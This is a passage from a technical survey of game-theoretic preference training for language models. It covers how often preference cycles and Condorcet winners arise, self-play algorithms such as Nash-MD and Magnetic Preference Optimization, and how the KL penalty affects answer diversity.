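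If thousands of good responses have nearly equal weights, even a large group may not produce a winner among them. But by the same inequality, a response with a large enough lead over every other is very likely to win. For example, if a million people judge 10¹⁰⁰ responses and one response has an expected margin of at least 0.011 over every other, it is the Condorcet winner with a probability of at least 99 percent. A population of that size is likely to lack a winner only if the best responses are within about one percentage point of each other.

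Under impartial culture all the weights are equal, so adding labelers doesn't favor any response. The chance of a Condorcet winner depends mainly on the number of alternatives. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites a result that this chance is at least 63 percent when there are seven. But the majorities become very small as the number of labelers grows. With m labelers, a typical margin is about 1/(2√m), or 0.016 for 1,000 labelers. At a KL penalty strength of 0.1, a margin of that size between two responses moves an even reference policy only to a split of 54 to 46.

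The effect is even smaller when there are many responses, because a response's probability depends on its win rate against the whole policy. Against a policy that spreads evenly over all the responses, this win rate is the response's average position across the labelers' lists. With m labelers, it typically differs from one half by about 1/√(12m), or 0.009 for 1,000 labelers. At τ = 0.1, this changes a typical response's probability by about 10 percent of its reference value. The regularized equilibrium therefore stays close to the reference, even when the unpenalized equilibrium is mixed.

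### Which limit describes language models

Liu and colleagues defend their choice of limit by noting that a developer has a finite number of labelers, while a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses.

Two features of the Luce model make this argument less decisive. First, the model puts a lower limit on the weights, so every response has some fixed minimum chance of beating any other. In practice, most possible texts are gibberish that almost nobody would prefer to a sensible answer, so there are far fewer serious competitors than texts. Second, the model ranks responses independently of their meaning, so a labeler who puts "I would go to Rome" first could easily put "Rome would be my choice" last. Real labelers would rank the two close together, so adding paraphrases does not add the independent competition that the theorem relies on. A cycle among paraphrases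 is possible, but it would make the language model vary its wording rather than its recommendation.

The better reply to the argument from large populations is that people may form blocs. In the Luce model, everyone draws from the same weights, so disagreement is noise that averages out. It does not average out if the population splits equally among three rotated rankings, as in the three-color experiment of Maura-Rivero and colleagues. Each option then beats one other by a two-thirds majority at any population size, and the cycle persists if the bloc sizes change, as long as each stays below one half.

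Some kinds of bloc do not produce cycles. Suppose people can place the possible answers on a single line, for example from cautious to adventurous travel advice, and each person likes an answer less the farther it is from their favorite. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that these preferences, called single-peaked, always yield a Condorcet winner if the number of voters is odd. Cycles require disagreement that does not fit on one line. Liu and colleagues also sampled random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6 percent were cyclic. Whether real disagreements resemble these cyclic cases is an empirical question.

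### Elections and polls

Elections provide the largest body of evidence on Condorcet winners. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 538 ranked-choice elections across the United States and finds a Condorcet winner in all but two. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation on Ranked-Choice Electoral Outcomes* (2023) finds one in all but 13 of 1,171 elections, most of which filled several seats. An older review of 37 studies, cited in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, concluded that majority cycles are possible but probably not widespread.

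Condorcet winners are less common outside politics. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and 26 percent of them have no Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a varied collection that treats Formula 1 seasons, the Tour de France and city rankings as elections. It separates strict Condorcet winners from weak ones, which tie with at least one option but lose to none. Always giving a weak winner is an equilibrium, so the game does not require mixing when one exists.

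| Data | Strict Condorcet winner | Only a weak winner | Mixing required |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All elections in the mixed collection** | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| **City rankings alone** | 37% | 28% | 35% |

We calculated the last column from the other two. Ties may also explain some of the online polls without a winner, since ties are common in small groups. So the share of those polls that require mixing could be well below 26 percent.

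These figures do not apply directly to language models. Political elections have thousands of voters, a few candidates, and often a main left-right divide, all of which make a Condorcet winner more likely. A prompt that asks for an opinion may have many more plausible answers, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* reports that in simulations the chance of a Condorcet winner generally falls as the number of alternatives rises.

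Whether a simulated election has a Condorcet winner depends heavily on the structure of the votes. In *Map of Elections*, 264 of 480 elections (55 percent) have one, but the share varies widely with how the votes are generated. Almost all elections have one when voters and candidates have positions in a three-dimensional or 20-dimensional cube, while only one election under impartial culture does. The number of dimensions alone therefore does not determine whether preferences have a winner.

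Even when mixing is necessary, the equilibrium may use only a few options. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) reports simulations in which maximal lotteries (unpenalized equilibrium policies) often do not randomize at all, especially with few alternatives. With up to 21 alternatives, the average lottery gives positive probability to fewer than four. The ordinary payoff also produced significantly lower entropy than one that records only which option has the majority. If language model preferences behaved like these simulated votes, required mixing would add some variety but leave out most of the available answers.

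### AI judges comparing answers to one prompt

Many developers replace human labelers with a language model that compares two responses. Such a judge can make enough comparisons to reveal cycles among responses to the same prompt, the kind that matters for the preference game. If a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, any cycles in those verdicts become part of the game, even if human preferences do not contain them.

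Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models as judges on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' responses in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers averaged the results across the two orders and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were not transitive. They repeated this for groups of models with large or small gaps in quality.

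| Quality gaps, from the best model to the worst | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Large, then large** | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| **Large, then small** | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| **Small, then large** | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| **Small, then small** | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive about twice as often when the three models were close in quality as when they were far apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was high throughout and hardly changed with the gap in quality. A judge that decided all three comparisons by coin flips would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25 percent of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to that, which suggests that much of its non-transitivity was noise or bias rather than a stable pattern of preferences.

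Position bias, the tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt, explains some of the non-transitivity. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the order of the responses changed at least one preference on more than 96 percent of the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, and its non-transitive cases were concentrated among the instructions where its preferences depended on the order. Averaging over both orders, instead of choosing one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity by 17 to 44 percent. Position bias was not the only cause, because some non-transitive cases remained even where every preference was the same in both orders. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but made non-transitive preferences more common.

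With three responses and no ties, a cycle means there is no Condorcet winner. The rates for GPT-4-Turbo therefore suggest that the equilibrium would be mixed on roughly 4 to 8 percent of instructions if a model could choose only among those three responses. Adding responses would create more chances for a cycle at the top, but also for a response that beats every member of the cycle. Both judges are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

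Cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues compared 20 whole models by averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. The averages still did not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68 percent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent. A deviation like this can make a ranking depend on the choice of comparison model, but without a cycle it does not make the equilibrium mixed.

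### Cycles below the top

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, a non-transitivity of 67.96 percent, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max to compare many models' answers to each AlpacaEval question. This is the share of answers that belong to any non-transitive group, wherever that group is in the ranking, so it does not show that the preference game usually requires mixing. If one answer beats all the others and the rest form a cycle, nearly every answer counts as non-transitive, but the unpenalized equilibrium always gives the winner.

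The treatment of ties raises the figure further. When the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, Yu and colleagues record a tie and draw links in both directions between them. If answer A beats answer B and both tie with answer C, the links lead from each answer to every other, directly or through C, so all three count as part of a non-transitive group. But A never loses, so always giving A is an equilibrium.

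Recording a tie also discards information. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) averaged the judge's probabilities for each verdict across the two orders, then picked the most likely verdict. With a small Llama model as judge and ties allowed, accuracy on one benchmark was 73.1 percent, compared with 56.7 percent when they picked a verdict for each order and combined the two. Inconsistent verdicts therefore often contain a usable preference, and this method would probably turn some of Yu and colleagues' ties into wins or losses.

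The rate of non-transitivity also depends on how developers train the judge. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, once on all of them and once without those that contributed to non-transitive groups. The filtering removed about a fifth of the data and lowered the smaller judge's rate from 64.28 to 50.50 percent, while its agreement with human judgments rose by 0.6 percentage points. Many of the cycles were therefore not needed to predict what people prefer.

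Cycles somewhere in a ranking are easy to find in other data too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 23 language models on 57 academic subjects, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. A search over sets of three measures found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. But 23 models form 1,771 groups of three, and three voters with random rankings would produce a cycle in one group out of 18, or about 98 cycles per subject. Finding at least one cycle is therefore weak evidence about whether the best models form one.

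### Human votes on language models

The closest human evidence comes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) computed the maximal lottery from the site's public votes and found that it gave all the probability to one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. These preferences therefore did not require mixing between whole models, even though many people with different tastes had voted.

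This was true despite large disagreements between groups. Khalaf and colleagues divided the votes by the language of the prompt and found that, for some pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups disagreed about which model was better 42 to 47 percent of the time. For example, voters outside the English group favored Gemini 2.0 Flash over Claude Opus 4 Thinking, even though Claude was stronger overall. To represent these differences, Khalaf and colleagues looked for a lottery that does as well as possible in the language group where it does worst. This lottery spread its probability over four models because of the new objective, since the ordinary equilibrium for the same votes was a single model.

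Combined votes can also hide a cycle within a group. In an invented example from the same paper, English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to both of its rivals, while Spanish-speaking voters have a three-way cycle. All the majorities are the same size. If English speakers make up more than half of the voters, model 1 is the Condorcet winner in the combined votes, which then contain no cycle. Combining prompts can have the same effect, because a model may win overall even if people's preferences among the answers to some prompts are cyclic. The LMArena result therefore does not rule out such cycles.

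Measuring directly how often human preferences produce a Condorcet winner would require many people to compare the same set of responses to the same prompt, with enough votes on each pair to identify the majority. We found no study that reports this. MT-Bench, one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used to test AI judges, has some of the necessary data. It contains 160 prompts with six responses each, and people have compared 1,814 of the 2,400 possible pairs. But each pair has only a few votes, so many pairs would be tied or have a majority that depends on who happened to vote.

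## What training produces

Even when the equilibrium is mixed, the trained model may not mix. A training algorithm changes the policy in many small steps, and when preferences form a cycle, the most common kind of step moves the policy around the equilibrium instead of toward it.

### Why self-play circles

In self-play, a policy improves by competing with itself. The standard rule, called the multiplicative update, raises the probability of responses that do well against the current policy:

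π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y beats π_t))

Here π_t is the policy after t steps and η is the step size. There is no penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy.

Suppose the only responses are rock, paper and scissors, and everyone prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. The unpenalized equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. The policy starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for rock, paper and scissors. Against this policy, rock wins 50 percent of the time, paper 62.5 percent and scissors 37.5 percent, so the first update shifts probability from scissors to paper. As paper becomes common, scissors starts to win, and then rock starts to win as scissors becomes common. The table shows our calculation for η = 2, a large step size that makes the pattern visible quickly.

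| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| **4** | 0.211 | 0.607 | 0.182 |
| **9** | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.755 |
| **14** | 0.869 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| **20** | 0.046 | 0.931 | 0.023 |
| **Average of steps 0 to 20** | 0.378 | 0.362 | 0.260 |

The leading response changes every few steps, and each new leader reaches a higher probability than the last. The model would nearly always answer rock if training stopped at step 14 and paper if it stopped at step 20, even though the preferences treat all three responses alike.

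The outward drift does not depend on the large step size. Let u be the policy that gives each response one third. One update changes the divergence KL(u, π) by

log Σ π_t(y) exp(η P(y beats π_t)) − η/2

The first term is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so it is at least as large as the average exponent. The average exponent is η/2 because a policy wins half of its comparisons with itself. The divergence therefore rises at every step unless all three win rates are equal, which happens only at the equilibrium. A smaller step size slows this increase but does not reverse it.

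The average of the policies behaves much better. Scissors beats the step-20 policy 94 percent of the time, but no response beats the average policy more than 56 percent of the time. If some response kept winning well over half of its comparisons, the updates would keep raising its probability, and a probability cannot exceed one. Working this out gives a bound on how often any response y beats the average of the first T policies:

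P(y beats average) ≤ ½ + log(1/π_0(y))/(ηT) + η/8

With η = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.25, the bound is about 52.6 percent after 1,000 steps. Taking enough sufficiently small steps can bring the average policy as close to an equilibrium as desired, while the individual policies keep circling.

### Keeping one model

To use the average policy, a developer would have to store every intermediate model and pick one at random for each answer. This is expensive for large models, so developers usually keep a single checkpoint, such as the last iterate. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives this cost as the reason to look for algorithms whose last iterate converges.

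In theory, Direct Nash Optimization (2024) returns an even mixture of all its policies, and only this mixture is guaranteed to approach the equilibrium. The practical version runs for three rounds and keeps one checkpoint. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements this version and notes that it does not inherit the theoretical guarantees.

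The practical version also scores responses differently. In theory, a response's score in each round is its win rate against the current policy, so when preferences form a cycle, the scores change as the policy changes. In practice, a stronger model scores each response from 0 to 6 on a rubric that covers qualities such as relevance and correctness. If those scores do not depend on the current policy, they give the responses a fixed ranking. The model then trains on transitive preferences, even if human judgments form a cycle.

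Averaging the models' parameters takes less storage than keeping every model, and Munos and colleagues tried it. They describe the averaged model as a first-order approximation to the average of the policies. The two can behave differently because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

Averaging is practical when the set of responses is small. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and apply the game to a batch of its answers. For each prompt they draw up to 64 responses, use a preference model to compare every pair, and compute an equilibrium over the batch. One of their two algorithms solves for the equilibrium directly. The other runs a form of self-play and returns the average of its policies, each of which is a list of at most 64 probabilities. On a general helpfulness dataset, the win rate against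 reference answers, as scored by an AI judge, rose from 44.1 percent for the original model to 68.8 percent with the direct method and 67.8 percent with self-play.

This procedure can produce the mixing that a cycle requires, at least among the sampled responses. Its output also varies for a reason unrelated to cycles. If one response in the batch beats all the others, the direct method always picks it, but the next user's batch contains different responses and may have a different winner.

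Self-play can train a single model to mix as the equilibrium requires, although it sometimes produces a lopsided policy instead. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' small model ended up choosing each color about a third of the time when preferences among three colors formed a cycle.

### How Nash-MD settles

Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, stops the policy from circling by pulling it toward the reference at every step. MD stands for mirror descent, the family of methods that includes the multiplicative update.

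First, the algorithm forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) μ(y)^(ητ)

A geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities. The weight on the reference is ητ, so a stronger penalty or a larger step pulls harder. The algorithm then applies a multiplicative update to the mixture, with the mixture itself as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) exp(η P(y beats π_t^μ))

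The proof of convergence follows the divergence from the regularized equilibrium π_τ to the current policy. At each step,

KL(π_τ, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ, π_t) + 2η²

The factor 1 − ητ shrinks the existing error, and 2η² allows for overshooting. Without a penalty the factor would be 1, and nothing in the inequality would offset the overshoot. With a penalty, the algorithm can make its steps smaller over time, so that the overshoot fades faster than the pull does. For the step size η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps

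KL(π_τ, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1))

If the reference in the rock-paper-scissors game is the starting policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and τ = 0.5, the weight on the reference is 1 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third, and it keeps falling.

| Nash-MD step | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| **1** | 0.492 | 0.316 | 0.192 |
| **5** | 0.469 | 0.327 | 0.205 |
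| **10** | 0.463 | 0.326 | 0.211 |
| **Regularized equilibrium** | 0.458 | 0.321 | 0.221 |

The last iterate converges, so the developer can keep a single model. But it converges to the regularized equilibrium, which still favors rock because the reference policy does. The algorithm also converges to a random policy when there is a Condorcet winner, so converging to a random policy does not show that the game requires randomness.

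The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty gets smaller. In their language model experiments, Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 training steps. Even if every step had followed Nash-MD exactly, the bound on the divergence would be 12.5, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about 1.25 million steps. A developer who weakens the penalty to get closer to the unpenalized equilibrium may therefore need to train much longer to get near either equilibrium. However, the bound can be very loose. In the example above, it is about 2.9 after ten steps, while the true divergence is about 0.0003.

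The version for language models also only approximates the theoretical algorithm. It takes one gradient step where that algorithm solves a whole optimization problem, and it mixes the two policies one token at a time, which gives a different distribution from mixing whole responses.

Munos and colleagues tested this version on summaries of online posts. A larger language model preferred the best Nash-MD model's summaries to those of a reward-trained baseline 59.8 percent of the time. They caution that this does not show one approach is superior, since the two relied on different learned models of preference. The experiment is an early demonstration that the method can train a language model. It measured win rates but did not measure how varied the summaries were, so it does not show whether the game increased diversity.

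### Moving the reference

Magnetic Preference Optimization is designed to make the last iterate converge to the unpenalized equilibrium. The name comes from treating the reference as a magnet that attracts the policy. The theoretical method works like COMAL, using each penalized solution as the next reference. Mathematicians call this a proximal-point method.

A short calculation shows why it converges. Let "old" be the current reference, "new" the regularized equilibrium for that reference, and π\* any unpenalized equilibrium policy. The fixed-point equation for the new policy gives

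KL(π\*, old) − KL(π\*, new) = KL(new, old) + [P(π\* beats new) − ½]/τ

Neither term on the right can be negative, because π\* wins at least half of its comparisons with any policy. Each round therefore brings the policy closer to every unpenalized equilibrium, unless the policy is already at one. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence converges to an unpenalized equilibrium.

The multiplicative update also has a moving reference, because it is the best reply to the old policy under a KL penalty toward that same policy, with τ = 1/η. It differs from the proximal-point step only in that it plays against the old policy instead of the new one. In rock-paper-scissors, this difference determines whether the policy moves toward equal thirds or away from them. The table shows one round of each from the same start, with τ = 0.5.

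| | Policy | Divergence from equal thirds |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting policy** | (0.500, 0.250, 0.250) | 0.057 |
| **Best reply to the old policy** | (0.492, 0.316, 0.192) | 0.072 |
| **Regularized equilibrium** | (0.458, 0.321, 0.221) | 0.044 |

To save memory, the implementation of Magnetic Preference Optimization replaces the reference and the opponent only at fixed intervals. If training within an interval runs to completion, the policy reaches the best reply to the old policy, which is again the multiplicative update. *RSPO* makes a similar observation about the method. A single model trained this way could therefore circle in a game with a cycle, even though the theoretical method would not.

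In an experiment on safety, Wang and colleagues trained a model with about two billion parameters for three rounds. GPT-4o judged its answers better than the starting model's 51.8 percent of the time after one round and 79.5 percent after three, with the rest split between losses and ties. Updating the reference also worked significantly better than keeping it fixed. These results support updating the reference to improve answers, but the experiment did not test whether the policy reached a mixed equilibrium. Safety judgments may well produce a clear ranking of answers, in which case no mixing is needed.

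Moving the reference keeps the mixing that a cycle requires but gradually removes the randomness that the penalty adds. The speed is easy to calculate when every margin is a difference between two scores, f(y) − f(y'). One round multiplies the probability of each response by exp(f(y)/τ) and rescales. The next round does the same to the result, so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(k f(y)/τ)

This is the regularized equilibrium for the original reference with a penalty strength of τ/k. The opponent makes no difference in such a game, so the result is the same whether each round finds the equilibrium or the best reply to the old policy. The table extends the earlier example, in which two responses start out equally likely, τ = 1 and 70 percent of people prefer the favorite.

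| Rounds | Equivalent penalty strength | Probability of the favorite |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.550 |
| **3** | 0.333 | 0.646 |
| **10** | 0.1 | 0.881 |
| **20** | 0.05 | 0.982 |
| **50** | 0.02 | 0.99995 |

But many experiments stop after three or four rounds, which in this game only divides the penalty strength by three or four. Much of a model's variety can therefore still come from the penalty, even when it is trained with a moving reference.

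### Measured diversity

*RSPO* measures response diversity under game-based training, comparing Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which uses the multiplicative update without a penalty toward a fixed reference, with versions that add such a penalty. All runs started from the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and used the same small preference model.

The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval and kept the first 200 tokens of each. They computed Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of each response overlaps with that of the others, so a lower score means more varied wording. The last column gives the AlpacaEval win rate after three rounds, adjusted for response length.

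| Penalty | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (SPPO)** | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.758 | 28.5% |
| **KL(π, μ)** | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.691 | 34.2% |
| **KL(π, μ) and KL(μ, π)** | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.714 | 35.4% |
| **Chi-square** | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.739 | 30.0% |

Training with the KL penalty produced the most varied wording by the third round, and training without a penalty produced the least. The runs shared a starting model and a preference model, so the penalty is the most plausible reason for the difference. The penalized models also had higher win rates, so the greater variety did not reduce quality by that measure. The types of penalty are harder to compare with one another because the researchers tuned the strength of each separately.

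The continued fall in overlap under the KL penalty is harder to explain. A penalty that only preserved the reference's variety should slow a decline in diversity, not increase it. *RSPO* suggests that the reference contains several modes, or clusters of likely responses, and that the penalty leads the trained policy to develop more of them. The policy may also have been passing through mixtures as it moved from responses the reference favored toward better ones, as in the transitive game whose entropy rose and then collapsed. The results do not include a score for the starting model, so they do not show whether any of the methods made the answers more varied than before training.

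The small rise in overlap without a penalty does not show that the equilibrium was pure. The experiment did not test whether the preference model's judgments contained cycles, and three rounds may have left the policy far from any equilibrium. In addition, Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording, so a model that recommends Rome in 16 different ways could score as more diverse than one that recommends two cities in similar sentences.

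A two-dimensional example in the same paper comes closer to testing the mechanism. Many points in the plane are about equally good, so the equilibrium allows variety but does not require it. The reference policy is uniform. Unpenalized self-play tended to converge on a single point, while the penalized version kept producing points across the good region. Exact multiplicative updates would not change the relative odds of truly tied points, so the collapse probably happened because repeated updates amplified small differences or errors in training. The penalty counteracts such errors by pulling the policy back toward the reference.

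Entropy would be another measure of diversity in these methods. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy and the variety of five-word sequences rose and fell together during reward-based training on mathematics, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Either measure can reveal variation in a model's answers without identifying its cause.

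### Early stopping and temperature

A model can also give varied answers because its training stopped early. In the two-response game, T multiplicative updates of size η from an even start give the favorite odds of exp(ηT(p − ½)), where p is the share of people who prefer it. With p = 0.7, 100 updates of size 0.1 give the favorite a probability of 0.881. The regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.1 has the same probability, although this training had no penalty toward a fixed reference and would have ended at a single response if continued.

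Language model training often stops well before an equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues split their prompts into three parts and generated new responses for each part in only one round, and *RSPO* did much the same in its main experiments. Most of the change on any one prompt therefore has to come from training on other prompts. Stopping early can also be sensible. When *RSPO* extended SPPO to nine rounds, SPPO's length-adjusted win rate peaked at 29.2 percent in the third round and fell to 24.5 percent by the ninth.

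Sampling temperature changes how much a trained model's answers vary. For one-token answers, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the favorite's log-odds are (p − ½)/(τT), so halving the temperature has the same effect as halving the penalty strength. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the developer changed the temperature or the penalty.

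Tsai and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 to generate training responses and 0.001 to evaluate the finished models. At 0.001 a model almost always picks its most likely next token, so the evaluation reveals little about how varied the policy is.

A low temperature can also remove mixing that the equilibrium requires. In the earlier cycle among three cities, the equilibrium policy recommends Venice half the time. At a temperature close to zero, a model with exactly this policy would always recommend Venice, and an opponent that always answered Naples would beat it 56 percent of the time.

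## What kind of diversity the KL penalty supplies

The variety that the KL penalty preserves comes from the reference policy. Preferences then change the probabilities of the responses that the reference policy could already give. The resulting distribution reflects both the reference policy and people's judgments, and it need not match the distribution of people's opinions.

### The two parts of the penalty

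Recall that subtracting the KL penalty rewards a policy both for its entropy and for choosing responses that are likely under the reference:

−τ KL(π, μ) = τ × (entropy of π) + τ Σ π(y) log μ(y)

We call the second part the cross-entropy term, because the sum is minus the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference.

Suppose 80 percent of people prefer Rome to Naples, but the reference policy recommends Rome only 10 percent of the time. The table shows how often, by our calculation, the preference game's equilibrium policy recommends Rome with each term alone and with both.

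| Penalty strength τ | Entropy term only | Cross-entropy term only | Full KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 82% | 0% | 33% |
| **0.1** | 95% | 100% | 69% |
| **0.05** | 99.8% | 100% | 98% |

With the cross-entropy term alone, the policy is deterministic. Rome's win rate is higher by 0.3, but its penalty is also higher, by τ log 9, because the reference is nine times as likely to recommend Naples. When τ exceeds about 0.137, the policy always recommends Naples. The entropy term therefore supplies all the randomness in this example, while the cross-entropy term shifts the policy toward the reference's more likely answer.

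Entropy alone would be a poor regularizer for a language model, because it treats all texts alike and most possible texts are gibberish. Suppose people always prefer a sensible text to gibberish and are otherwise indifferent. Each sensible text then has a win rate exactly 0.5 higher than each gibberish text. At τ = 0.1 and with no cross-entropy term, that makes a sensible text 148 times as likely as a gibberish one. Most answers would still be gibberish if gibberish texts outnumbered sensible ones by more than 148 to 1. The cross-entropy term prevents this, but it also favors the sensible texts that the reference model makes more likely.

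The penalty therefore preserves little variety when the reference model has little. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions, where a program checks whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved a set of graph-coloring problems correctly on all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colorings. If a developer used such a model as the reference, even a very strong penalty would preserve almost no variety on these problems.

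### How reward-based training amplifies a majority

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the KL penalty is why models give a narrow range of answers after preference training. They study reward-based training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same optimal policy. When there are two responses and the reference model gives them equal probability, the optimal policy's odds of choosing one over the other are the population's preference odds raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the weight on the KL penalty.

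If 80 percent of people prefer one response, the population's odds are four to one. At τ = 0.1, the policy's odds are 4¹⁰ to one, so it gives the majority's choice about 99.9999 percent of the time. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1. At τ = 0.01, even if only 52 percent of people prefer one of two synonyms, the model chooses it 99.97 percent of the time.

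With the same 80/20 split, an even reference and τ = 0.1, the penalized preference game gives the majority's choice odds of e³, or a probability of about 95 percent. Reward-based training would give the same probability at a penalty strength of about 0.46, so the gap between the two methods again reflects the different scales of their payoffs rather than greater diversity in games.

Slocum and colleagues' diagnosis needs a qualification. The reward amplifies the majority's share because it outweighs a weak entropy term, and removing the KL penalty would raise that share to 100 percent. Their more persuasive complaint is that the KL penalty ties entropy to the pull toward the reference, so a developer who wants more of the first has to accept more of the second.

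### Separate weights for the two terms

Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term a weight of α and the cross-entropy term a weight of β. The optimal policy becomes

π(y) ∝ μ(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL penalty. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which 80 percent of people prefer Rome and the reference recommends it 10 percent of the time.

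| Entropy weight α | Cross-entropy weight β | How often the policy recommends Rome |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.1 | 99.999% |
| **1** | 1 | 31% |
| **1** | 0.1 | 76% |
| **1** | 0 | 80% |

Raising the weight on the whole KL penalty to 1 makes the policy varied, but it recommends the less popular city most of the time. Raising only the entropy weight brings the policy close to the population's split. Slocum and colleagues describe the case α = 1 as proportional representation, but the policy matches the population's split exactly only if the reference gives both cities equal probability or has no weight.

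The formula also shows that separate weights flatten the DPO policy by raising the probability of each complete response to the power β/α. Ordinary sampling temperature instead flattens the distribution of each token, and small increases in the chance of a bad token add up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being an error, about 26 percent of 300-token answers contain at least one. Flattening whole responses keeps their ranking by probability, so a coherent answer that was more likely than a garbled one stays more likely.

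To test the method, Slocum and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They held β at 0.1, varied α, and generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The DPO model often reused the same doctor's name and family relationship when prompted for short stories about a doctor and a relative. Soft Preference Learning produced more varied stories without the non-words that appeared at high sampling temperatures.

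Soft Preference Learning traded off diversity and quality better than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling across nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. On six of the nine, it also beat three sampling methods more sophisticated than ordinary temperature. Quality still declined when α was large, and the best settings lay between the ordinary penalty and proportional representation.

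The variety also helped on difficult grade-school mathematics problems. With 128 attempts at each, the method outperformed ordinary DPO by 10 percent and DPO with a higher temperature by 4 percent. Ordinary DPO remained best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works. On multiple-choice questions, raising α made the model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy.

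*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favorable results for Soft Preference Learning, in a comparison of several training methods on four models from the Qwen and Llama families. Soft Preference Learning usually produced more diverse answers than standard training, but its results varied greatly between models. On Llama-3.1-8B it produced the least diverse answers of any method tested, and on both Llama models its quality fell below that of the starting model. Although separate weights define a more varied target, training may not reach it.

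### Why papers disagree about the penalty

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which studies models that grade reasoning steps, includes a proof that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on a few responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, though both papers start from the same formula for the optimal policy.

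The adversarial-training paper and GX-Chen and colleagues define collapse differently. In the adversarial-training paper, a policy avoids collapse if it gives every response some probability, so a policy that gives the majority's choice 99.9999 percent of the time passes. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether every high-reward response has a high probability, and by that test the same policy fails if another response is nearly as good.

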